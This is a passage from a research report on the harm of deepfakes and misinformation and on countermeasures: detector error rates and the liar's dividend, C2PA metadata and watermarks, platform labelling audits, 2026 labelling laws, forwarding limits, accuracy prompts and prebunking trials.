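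These results contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to. Schiff and colleagues compared denying a video with staying silent, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared denying it with apologizing, which confirms the accusation and may lower ratings by itself. The deepfake claim raised participants' belief that the video was fake by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale, but this increase accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The sample was also small, and few participants would have known the politicians.

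Audiences can reject true evidence without prompting from a politician. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes people dismissing truthful material as a "perceived AI deepfake" when they dislike it.

Better detectors could make false denials less plausible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability. For a recording that has no provenance mark and that a detector has not flagged, it is the remaining chance that the recording is fake:

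liar's dividend = q(1 − s)/[q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

Here q is the fraction of such recordings that people believe to be fake before any check, and s and f are again the detector's recall and false-positive rate. If q is 20%, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate lowers the dividend from 20% to 2.5%. With Gemini-3.8-Flash's scores on images, the dividend would be about 9%. The best average result for the conventional video detectors was 7.5% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. At those rates the dividend would be 19.6%, so a false denial would be almost as credible after the recording passed the check as before.

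If the detector with 90% recall wrongly flagged the genuine recording, the denial would become much more believable. A viewer who had thought the recording 20% likely to be fake should now think it 96% likely. A politician can issue a denial within minutes, while reporters may need days to find the original file or a witness. Slow verification can therefore help people who falsely deny genuine recordings, as well as people who spread fakes.

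## Audits of provenance marks and AI labels

A detector has to infer from a finished file that AI made it. A provenance mark records that fact when the file is created, so a platform that reads the mark at upload can label the file before anyone sees it. The two main kinds are signed metadata, which is attached to the picture, and watermarks, which are embedded in the picture.

### How signed metadata works

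The leading standard for signed metadata, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A generator that follows the standard writes a block of data called a manifest, which typically names the tool and describes the file as AI-generated. The generator also adds a hash, a short code computed from the picture that changes if anyone alters the picture, and then signs the manifest with a secret key.

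Anyone with a free checking tool can then verify the signature and compute the hash again. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the manifest is genuine and nobody has changed the picture since it was signed. An editing program that supports C2PA adds a second signed manifest that refers to the first, so the file keeps its history. Other programs usually drop the manifest or leave one that no longer matches the picture.

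The signature makes a forged record easy to spot, but it can't stop anyone from deleting the record, and the file then looks like one that never had a record. People often delete the record by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test of OpenAI's Sora in which the download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a video without them. Indicator found that saving an AI video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on, as did cropping it.

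### How watermarks work

SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, is the best-known invisible watermark. For images, one neural network makes changes across the pixels that are too small for people to see, and another looks for the resulting pattern. Because the pattern is in the picture, it can survive a screenshot or a crop that would remove metadata, though heavy editing or a deliberate attack can weaken it. In five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, Google's Gemini chatbot recognised every image from Google's generator after the visible watermark was removed, but five tests are too few to estimate a failure rate.

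| Mark | After a crop or edit | After a screenshot | After re-uploading | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Survives only in software that supports it | Lost | Survives only if the platform keeps it | Anyone with a checking tool |
| Invisible watermark | Usually survives | Usually survives | Usually survives | Anyone with access to the right detector |
| Visible logo | Survives unless someone removes it | Survives | Survives | Any viewer |
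| Platform's label | Stays with the post | Lost unless in the picture | Lost | Viewers of that post |

A watermark is more durable than metadata, but fewer people can read it. In October 2025, the detectors for Sora's invisible mark and for SynthID were still closed to the public, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Meta and TikTok have since introduced detectors, EBU Spotlight reports, but access remains patchy. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers after new laws took effect in August 2026 (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own generator.

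Metadata and watermarks fail in different ways, so using both helps. If half of all copies keep their metadata, 80% keep their watermark, and the two kinds of failure are unrelated, then 90% keep at least one. Under the European code of practice, AI providers should use both, according to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for news media. The code also describes an optional third method, in which the provider keeps a record or "fingerprint" of each output and compares suspicious files with those records.

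### Coverage as a chain

Provenance is the only approach that can reliably identify a particular AI-generated file before anyone views it. A detector can be just as fast, but its false alarms make automatic action risky. A valid signature is very hard to forge, so a platform can act on it without waiting for flags, reviewers or raters. Because the platform can act before the first view, the remaining share in the harm formula is 100%.

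That advantage depends on a chain of four links. The generator has to add a mark, the mark has to survive until upload, the platform has to read it and show a label, and the viewer has to notice the label. This gives

coverage = share of generators that mark × share of marks that survive × share of platforms that read them × share of viewers who notice

Strictly, each generator should be weighted by how much deceptive content people make with it, and each platform by the views it supplies. If each of the four links works 80% of the time, coverage is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Perfecting one link raises coverage to 51%. If one link works only 14% of the time and the others still work 80%, coverage falls to 7%.

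The formula also assumes that the links fail independently. This is reasonable for someone who reposts a clip without thinking about where it came from, but someone who wants to deceive needs to break only one link and will look for the weakest. They can, for instance, use a tool that adds no marks, or record the screen. Real coverage of deliberate deception is therefore probably lower than the product of the averages.

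### What happened to marked files

The Washington Post tested eight major platforms with a single Sora video. Reporters confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, including the phrase "Created using Generative AI", then posted it on each platform with the default settings. The Post found that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a description they had to click to see.

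One video can't give a reliable rate for each platform, but the result shows that labeling a video and preserving its mark can fail separately. A platform can read a mark, show a label and still remove the mark from the copy it serves. Viewers of that post would see the label, but anyone who downloaded the video and reposted it elsewhere would pass on an unmarked file. If half of the marks survive each repost, only one in eight survives three reposts.

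Indicator ran a larger test at about the same time, publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no others, and Indicator found that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings.

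The two tests aren't directly comparable. Indicator used many images as well as videos, while the other test used one video. Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images, so the video test was bound to make them look worse.

Most platforms had improved by March 2026. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) describes which marks the platforms recognised.

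| Platform | Share labelled | Marks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI, but Meta's missed |
| TikTok | About 33% | Meta's missed |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some from Meta |

The failures came largely from incompatible formats. OpenAI and Google put the AI disclosure inside a C2PA manifest but used different versions of the standard. Meta put it in an older photo metadata format. LinkedIn checked only for C2PA, and Instagram checked only for the older metadata. Pinterest checked for both but couldn't interpret Google's version.

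This probably explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest had the same score. If a third of the test files came from each company, a platform that recognised two companies' marks perfectly and missed the third's would label 67%. A platform could fix these misses, unlike a detector's errors, by supporting another format. IPTC recommends that every generator write the disclosure in both places.

### Replacing the guesses with measurements

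The March audit measures two of the links together, namely whether a file carried a usable mark and whether the platform labelled the file. The files came from companies that have promised to mark their output. The simple average across the five platforms is 46%. Weighting by audience would probably lower it, because Instagram did worst and is far larger than LinkedIn or Pinterest.

Nobody has a good measurement of the other links. If 80% of deceptive AI content comes from companies like those in the audit, and 80% of viewers notice a label, coverage is 0.8 × 0.46 × 0.8, or about 29%. If saving, cropping or recording also removes the marks from half of the files before upload, coverage falls to about 15%. On Instagram alone, the same assumptions give less than 5%.

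If labels cover 15% of deepfakes and remove 63% of a labeled deepfake's influence, as one did in the experiment with the fictional official, labeling at upload would prevent about 9% of the harm. Labels added after 6.25 hours, when half of the views were still to come, would prevent just as much if they covered 30% of deepfakes, so doubling coverage would make up for the delay in this example.

The first link is the hardest to measure because people who deceive others can choose their tools. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reports that Sora and Google's Veo both added a visible watermark and invisible metadata. But The Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials, and that websites already offered to remove the watermark. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer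 can often turn the marking off.

Platforms also cannot rely on people to disclose AI content. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos from the 2026 US midterm campaigns that were made at least partly with AI. More than 70% carried no disclosure, Fortune reported that month in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The true share may be higher, since undisclosed AI videos are easier to miss. But not all of these videos were deceptive, as some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage.

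### Labels lost between platforms

A video of the philanthropist Susan Dell shows how a disclosure can disappear even when the creator is open about using AI. On 16 October 2026, an Instagram account that specialises in realistic AI images posted a clip of Dell dancing in a red dress, with an AI disclaimer and a caption that named the software. A week later, another Instagram account posted the clip with a long caption explaining that it was AI-generated fiction about a conspiracy theory.

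On 28 October, 12 days after the first post, an account on X shared the video with the words "OMG, this isn't AI. something broke her!!!" The disclaimer and captions were part of the Instagram posts, not the video, so the X post didn't include them. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) identified the video as AI-generated the next day.

The names of both Instagram accounts were still visible in the clip and led the fact-checker back to the disclosures. The detectors gave less clear results. One rated the clip 87.5% likely to be AI-generated, while another's score was only 4% for the opening but later rose to 99%. A viewer on X could have followed the same names, but few people investigate a clip before reacting to it.

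Detection took no time here because the creator had disclosed the use of AI in the first post. The spread to X wasn't especially fast. The deception was possible because the video reached X without the disclosure.

The gap can be much longer. Another *Fact Check* by Lead Stories (2026) concerns a video of a huge wave engulfing a ship. An Instagram account posted it with an AI label on 14 March, and an X account posted it as real footage, without a label, on 5 October. Lead Stories could not find the original creator, and the Instagram caption suggests that the clip had already gone viral elsewhere.

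These two cases show why a mark inside the file is more useful than a label on the post. If the Dell video had reached X with a readable mark and X had checked for it, X could have labelled the clip before anyone there saw it. The cases can't show how often labels disappear, since fact-checkers have no reason to write about a repost that keeps its disclosure.

### What a missing label suggests to viewers

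Labelling only some fakes can make the rest more convincing, because viewers who often see AI labels may assume that a video without one is real. Psychologists call the equivalent effect for fact-checks the "implied truth effect".

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how putting warnings on some false headlines affects belief in the others and willingness to share them. In the first of two experiments, with 5,271 people, the warnings made false headlines without one seem slightly more accurate. In the second, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. With no warnings, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, the figure fell to 16.1% for those headlines but rose to 36.2% for the other false ones.

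On these numbers, warnings reduce sharing of the false headlines that carry them by 13.7 points and increase sharing of those that don't by 6.4 points. The two effects balance when about 32% of false headlines carry a warning. In the calculation above, only 18% of fakes carry a label, before allowing for viewers who don't notice it. If the same share of false headlines carried a warning, overall sharing of falsehoods would rise by nearly three points.

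The real threshold for AI labels could be quite different, because the experiment used text headlines with strong warnings that they were false, and it measured intentions rather than behavior. The size of the effect probably also depends on how common labels are, since people who rarely see one have little reason to infer anything from its absence.

The formula for the liar's dividend also shows when viewers are likely to misjudge unlabelled videos. For this use, the share of AI videos that carry a label replaces the detector's recall, and no real video is assumed to carry one. Suppose a viewer thinks that 20% of videos are AI-generated. If 18% of those carry a label, the chance that an unlabelled video is AI-generated is 17%, so a missing label should hardly reassure anyone. A viewer who wrongly believes that platforms label 90% of AI videos would put the chance at about 2%. The danger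 comes mainly from overestimating how many AI videos are labelled, and platforms encourage this when they promise labels that they don't deliver.

AI labels can also affect trust in content that AI had no part in. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. Labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the false claims they illustrated, as intended, but also in true claims. When some images carried labels, false claims illustrated with human-made pictures became more credible. This side effect is serious because real pictures with misleading captions were far more common than AI images among the posts with notes on X. More complete AI labelling could make it worse, since viewers would have better reason to treat unlabelled pictures as real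 without questioning their captions.

Marking authentic content may reduce the problem. When Pennycook and colleagues also labelled some true headlines as verified, people would have shared 26.9% of the unlabelled false ones, slightly fewer than with no labels. An unlabelled headline then looked unchecked instead of approved. Cameras that sign their pictures could have a similar effect, though a signed photograph can still carry a false caption. Signing would also make it harder for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake.

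### Labelling duties in December 2026

Laws in the European Union, California and India now require some of these steps. They differ most in what platforms must do.

| Jurisdiction | Generators must mark content | Platforms must keep marks | Platforms must show labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Not under Article 50 | Not under Article 50 |
| California | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
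| India | Yes | Yes | Yes, for large platforms |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for marking and labelling AI-generated content. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that marking means adding a signal that software can detect, while labelling means giving people a visible notice. Companies that provide generative AI must mark the audio, images, video and text it produces. Organisations that use these systems must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The labelling duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, so someone who posts a deepfake as a hobby generally doesn't have to label it.

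These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market before that date had until 2 December to mark their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and that grace period is now over. The maximum fine for failing to mark content is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The March audit predates the marking duty for every generator it covered, so a new audit might well find more usable marks.

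The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how companies can meet their legal duties. Signing is voluntary, but the duties also apply to companies that don't sign. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part on marking and 219 the part on labelling (European Commission, 2026). The list of signatories includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Midjourney, xAI or ByteDance, whose Seedance model produced the Susan Dell video.

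Text is harder to mark than video because a short passage leaves little room for a hidden pattern and copying it removes any metadata. The EU rules still cover text, while California's law covers only images, video and audio. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August, initially for generators with more than a million monthly users. It required them to add hidden marks, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. On 30 September, an amendment, SB 1000, extended the law to all publicly accessible generators, with a few exceptions, and dropped the requirement to offer a visible label. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the hidden mark must name the provider and the system, give the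 time of creation and be extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Minor changes such as cropping or colour correction don't count as AI alterations.

For the rest of 2026, California's act requires hidden marks but doesn't require platforms to show viewers what the marks contain. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check for marks that follow widely adopted standards, tell users clearly when content is AI-generated and let them inspect the details. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer provenance marks from 2028.

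The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the new protections. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the text of a narrower ban, which forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible. The ban doesn't cover a user who screen-records a video.

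India's rules cover more stages, from generating content to uploading it. Since 20 February 2026, the amendments that shortened the country's removal deadlines have also required services that generate realistic synthetic content to label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Services must not let users remove the label or metadata. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer and label any that is. These checks could identify synthetic files that have lost their marks, but only if the uploader is honest or the platform's detector works.

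California's platform duties could have a large effect if companies comply. In the example with 15% coverage, half of the marked files lost their marks before upload, and platforms labelled 46% of the rest. If platforms labelled every file that still had its mark, coverage would rise to 32%. If they also stopped stripping marks, and 80% of marked files kept theirs as a result, coverage would reach 51%.

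## Trials of slowing the spread and warning people in advance

Labels and removals can work only after a person or software has recognised a fake, but other measures don't require checking each item. For example, a messaging app can limit how many chats a user forwards anything to, and an advertisement can teach people about manipulation before they encounter it. Because these measures work from the first view, the remaining share in the harm formula is 100%, and coverage can be nearly as high. They are usually weakest on e, the fraction of later harm they prevent.

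### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

WhatsApp originally let users forward a message to up to 256 chats at once, then cut the limit to 20 and later to five. To estimate the effect, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, collected messages from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They tracked 784,000 different images around elections and mapped the links between groups through shared members.

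The team then simulated the spread of a message through these networks. Anyone who received the message could forward it to a limited number of groups, and everyone in those groups then received it. Low limits slowed the spread by a factor of ten, and by up to a hundred compared with the original limit of 256, but a highly viral message still reached the whole network.

That last result follows partly from the model's design. In the basic version nobody loses interest in a message, so a limit can delay its arrival but hardly affects whether people receive it. The team therefore also tested messages that circulated for a limited time. With a limit of five, a message that circulated for 100 steps still reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 steps reached nearly all of them. In a version that used the real gaps between posts, a message reached 60% of the Indian users within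 200 minutes, even with the limit in place.

A delay also helps if a correction arrives in the meantime. About 80% of the images disappeared within two days. But among images posted in at least two groups in Brazil and India, about 40% of shares came more than a day after the first, and 20% came more than a week after, so a fact-check that took a day could still precede many shares. However, WhatsApp encrypts messages, so it can't easily check them or attach a label, and the correction has to reach people some other way. The data leave out private groups, where most conversations take place.

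### Prompts before resharing

A prompt before resharing gives people a chance to change their minds. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) cites online experiments in which people shared less false information if they first had to explain why a headline was true or false. Twitter had only limited success with a similar measure, which steered users from plain retweets to "quote tweets" that required a comment.

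Most people who want to share something still share it after seeing a prompt. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), participants who had chosen to share disinformation saw a prompt and then decided again. 77.9% still shared it after a prompt of the kind platforms already use, compared with 69.8% after a prompt to take another perspective and 66.3% after one designed to distract them from their emotions. Some people might have changed their answer only because they had to decide twice, so the prompts may have had less effect than these figures suggest.

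Small reductions in resharing compound along a cascade. If a prompt stopped 22% of reshares, it would cut the average cascade from 10 sharers to about 3.4 for posts with a reproduction number of 0.9, but only from 1.9 to 1.6 for those with a reproduction number of 0.46.

### Accuracy prompts

Accuracy prompts remind people to think about whether content is true, for example by asking them to rate one unrelated headline. The theory is that most people want to share accurate news but don't think about accuracy while scrolling. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined all 20 experiments their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines was 0.341 without a prompt and 0.309 with one, a drop of about 10%. Willingness to share true headlines barely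 changed.

*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports that the same experiments showed a 72% increase in "sharing discernment", the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines. Both numbers are correct. The gap was only about 0.05 without a prompt, so widening it by 0.04 is a large percentage increase.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, found no effect in a first sample of 701 people and a small one after adding 882 more. They suspected that the effect fades and depends on political allegiance (Association for Psychological Science's *A ‘Nudge’ May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*). Researchers on both sides of the dispute then analysed 21 experiments together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024). Prompts improved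 sharing discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 versions of the analysis, but the effect of prompts that used a single headline differed significantly by partisanship.

The effect is smaller on real platforms. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024), by Lin, Garro and colleagues, reports two randomised trials. The Facebook trial included 33 million users, and accuracy prompts replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary advertisements per person over three weeks. The Twitter trial included 75,763 users, and people in the treatment group saw about three prompts a day for at least eight days. The table compares these trials with the survey experiments and with an experiment on Facebook Messenger, *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria*.

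| Setting | What researchers measured | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 survey experiments | Willingness to share false headlines | 10% |
| Facebook Messenger, Kenya and Nigeria | Sharing of misinformation about COVID-19 | 4.9% |
| Twitter, repeated prompts | Chance of sharing low-quality content, among active users who had done so before | 3.7–6.3% |
| Facebook, the hour after the first prompt | Chance of sharing misinformation, among users who had done so in the previous week | 2.6% |

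The Facebook effect is tiny in absolute terms. About 2.2% of recent sharers in the control group shared misinformation in that hour, so the prompt kept roughly one recent sharer in 1,750 from sharing it. Lin and colleagues found no detectable effect over the full three weeks.

Researchers disagree about how long the effect of prompts lasts partly because studies measured it over different periods. Pennycook and Rand found no significant weakening over a series of headlines, but people get through those in minutes. The Facebook trial suggests that the effect of an occasional reminder does not last, while the Twitter trial suggests that frequent reminders can sustain it. Nobody knows how well prompts work on the few accounts that share very large amounts of misinformation.

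Even a weak prompt could reduce sharing about as much as Community Notes do. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes cut total reposts by about 2% across all posts for which someone had proposed one. If a platform could use prompts to sustain a 2.6% reduction in the sharing of false posts, the effect would be slightly larger, even before counting reshares prevented further along the cascade.

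### A Facebook feed without reshares

Less exposure to falsehoods may not mean less harm. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested part of the link between exposure and harm in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*. They randomly selected users from Americans who had agreed to take part and removed every reshared post from their Facebook feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. The R Street Institute reports that reshares made up an estimated quarter of the posts people saw.

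Without reshares, people saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less. But neither their political attitudes nor political polarisation changed significantly. In a companion experiment, showing posts in chronological order had no significant effect on key attitudes either. Guess concluded that these platform features strongly shape what people see on the platform, but that there is "limited evidence" that they affect people's politics off it (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

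In the harm formula, N fell, but d, the harm per view, was too small to detect if harm means a change in political attitudes. This is good evidence that three months of ordinary political reshares do not greatly change people's opinions. It is weaker evidence about a single convincing fake, because attitudes towards a party form over years from many sources, whereas a viewer who believes that the tap water is poisoned may act on it the same day.

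The experiment also changed some people's feeds while everyone else's stayed the same, so it couldn't measure what would happen if a whole country saw fewer reshares. Journalists and politicians might respond to different stories, for example.

One result suggests that exposure does affect factual beliefs. People whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news, although Guess and colleagues are unsure how far this applies to other users. People who learn true facts from reshares can presumably learn false ones the same way. The finding is also a reason for caution about limiting all reshares, whether true or false, because the loss of knowledge was easier to detect than any political benefit.

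### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker slows or pauses any post that is spreading unusually fast until someone has reviewed it. It can start before anyone has judged the post, though lifting it still depends on that judgment. In simulations by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, a modest version that only reduced a story's virality prevented almost as many posts as removing the story at the same moment.

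De Freitas Melo and colleagues propose a "quarantine" for WhatsApp that would temporarily restrict the forwarding of suspect content, or any forwarding by suspect users, especially during elections. In their model, at around step 50, enough people have received a message for someone to identify it, but many have not yet passed it on. To intervene then, WhatsApp would need a way to recognise suspect messages despite the encryption.

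Facebook used something close to a circuit breaker in October 2020, when it reduced the distribution of a *New York Post* article about Hunter Biden while the article awaited a possible fact-check. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, wrote in 2024 that the company should not have done so. The case shows how a circuit breaker can hold back legitimate reporting, but it involved one story and was not a controlled test, so it can't show how much exposure a circuit breaker would prevent.

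True posts could lose many of their views. Suppose a platform pauses every fast-growing post after half an hour and takes four hours to review it. If interest in a post halves every 6.25 hours, a fake that is never restored loses 95% of its views, while a true post loses about 34% because interest fades during the pause. If interest halves every 80 minutes, the true post loses about two thirds.

Most fast-growing posts are probably true. If one in 20 is false and all have equal audiences, a platform with the longer half-life would prevent about seven views of true posts for every view of a fake it prevented. Halving the spread during the review, instead of stopping it, would lower the ratio to about four to one.

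Counting views understates the harm of delaying urgent news, since a flood warning that arrives four hours late may be useless. A platform could exempt emergency services and established newsrooms from the delay, but the first report of a disaster often comes from an unknown witness.

### Inoculation videos

Prebunking tries to make each view of a deceptive claim less harmful, rather than slow the claim's spread. Most versions follow inoculation theory, which compares persuasion to infection. People first get a warning that someone may try to manipulate them, then see a weakened example of the trick and an explanation of what is wrong with it. A lesson about a general technique can apply to claims that nobody has checked yet.

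Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short cartoons about techniques such as scapegoating, false dichotomies and emotionally manipulative language (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either a cartoon or an unrelated video of similar length, then rated ten invented social media posts. The cartoons improved people's recognition of the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The effects on which posts they would share were smaller, at 0.10 to 0.34, and not all were statistically significant.

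The team then ran two of the cartoons as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of these viewers answered one question, in which they had to name the technique used in a headline. One headline, for example, treated better schools and less street crime as an either-or choice. They did about 5% better than similar users who had not seen a cartoon. The standardised effect was 0.09, just below the 0.10 the team had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

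This field test can't show whether viewers had become more discerning or merely more suspicious, because every headline contained a manipulation technique. Someone who had started to see manipulation everywhere could also have scored better.

A later study, *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem. Before the 2024 European elections, Google and its partners showed inoculation videos to more than 120 million YouTube users, but the average improvement in YouTube's own surveys was only 1.53%. The study then tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 or over. The 50-second versions made manipulative posts seem more manipulative but didn't significantly change ratings of neutral posts, which suggests better judgement. The effects were small, at about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations across measures,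 and the 20-second versions worked less consistently.

One of these videos dealt with pictures taken out of context, which are more common than AI fakes among misleading posts on X. But the test described the mismatch to participants, such as a peaceful photo under a headline about a violent protest. Outside the test, a miscaptioned picture usually fits its caption, so knowing about the trick may not be enough to spot it.

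### Whether inoculation changes behaviour

People may recognise a technique when a researcher asks about it but not think of it while scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed people the cartoon about emotional language partway through a simulated feed. Across four experiments with 3,832 participants, it reduced sharing of manipulative posts when every post in the feed was invented to test that one technique, but not when the feed contained real tweets or invented posts with other techniques. The real tweets were emotional but not necessarily misleading, so sharing them was not always a mistake.

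In a trial on Twitter, too few of the targeted users saw the emotional-language video to show whether it reduces harmful sharing. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted 967,640 users with either that video or a control video and found no meaningful change in what they posted. But because of Twitter's privacy rules, only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw a video, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones. If the emotional-language video had cut harmful sharing by 5% among those who saw it, the average across the whole group would have fallen by less than 0.4%.

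The team also found that the same noisy data could give significant results in opposite directions, depending on whether they measured over one hour, six hours or a day. Other trials should therefore choose their time window in advance.

The same paper also cites research in which this video's effect on recognising the technique faded within 48 hours. If each view protects a person for two days, protecting them throughout a 30-day election campaign would take 15 views. The YouTube advertisements cost about five cents per view, so this would cost about 75 cents per person, or $75 million for 100 million voters. Prebunking would be much more practical if its effects lasted longer.

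### Prebunking against AI-generated claims

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested prebunking against falsehoods written by AI. They used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, then grouped the strategies into 13 types, such as appeals to authority or fear. The full briefing taught these types and added a reminder that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false.

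In the experiment, 749 American adults received this briefing, one of three other briefings or none. Each then rated 20 claims from 1 to 7 for believability. Thirteen were false claims from an AI model, and seven were true claims from news outlets and official sources. The full briefing widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics and 0.04 for claims on familiar ones. An accuracy prompt made no significant difference.

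The result for unfamiliar topics is the most relevant to speed, since a new falsehood spreads fastest when few people know anything about the subject. That result is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.80. Belief in true claims stayed the same under every briefing, so the briefings did not make people cynical.

Descriptions of manipulation can also lead a language model to rate true claims as less believable. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the strategies without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell, which narrowed the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96. A platform that uses a language model to screen new posts could therefore make the model worse at separating true claims from false ones by teaching it only what manipulation looks like.

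These were written claims, but a realistic video can deceive without any persuasive language. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* suggests showing people AI-generated media in advance, so they learn what the tools can do and practise spotting the results. It also warns that inoculation games have sometimes made people more sceptical in general without making them better at telling true from false. In Sudan, where people already dismiss true material as AI-made, such training could make it easier to deny a genuine recording.

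### The cost to true content

A measure that applies without judging whether content is true can't misjudge it, but may still hold back true content. Suppose 1% of reshares carry a falsehood. Out of 10,000 reshares, a limit that blocks 10% at random would stop 10 false ones and 990 true ones. A detector with 60% recall and a 1.6% false-positive rate, the scores of the best model on the images collected by Yu and colleagues, would stop 60 false reshares and 158 true ones.

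The detector looks much better on these numbers, but its mistakes may block particular people's posts entirely. A general forwarding limit restricts everyone slightly and gives no government or company the power to choose which claims to suppress. The detector's result also depends on its recall, the share of fakes it catches, which can fall sharply when a new generator appears, while a forwarding limit works equally well whichever tool made the fake.

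Accuracy prompts could avoid much of this trade-off if they affect only false content. In the Facebook trial, recent sharers of misinformation posted about 3% fewer misinformation posts in the hour after a prompt. Their other posts fell by an estimated 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. But if that drop were real and 1% of posts were false, the prompt would prevent about 20 true posts for every false one. More forceful prompts may reduce the sharing of true content more. In *Good news or bad news?*, a prompt that told high-school students to be wary of positive content reduced their willingness to share false information substantially and true information slightly.

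Platforms also lose engagement when they slow sharing. Clicks and reactions fell when Facebook removed reshares. Hause Lin, who worked on the accuracy-prompt trials, gives another example in Glauser's *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026). In Nigeria, celebrity videos against ethnic hatred made people less likely to share hateful posts, but those people also spent less time on Twitter. A company that earns money from attention therefore has a reason to avoid such measures even when they work.

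## Incidents in which harm came fast or needed no public spread

Most of the evidence on labels, removals and slower sharing concerns posts that collect views over hours or days. Some deception causes harm within minutes or just before a deadline, and some reaches only one person at a time. In these cases, a post's half-life is a poor guide to how much time there is to respond.

### Three public fakes

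| | Pentagon explosion image | Slovak election audio | Irish withdrawal video |
|---|---|---|---|
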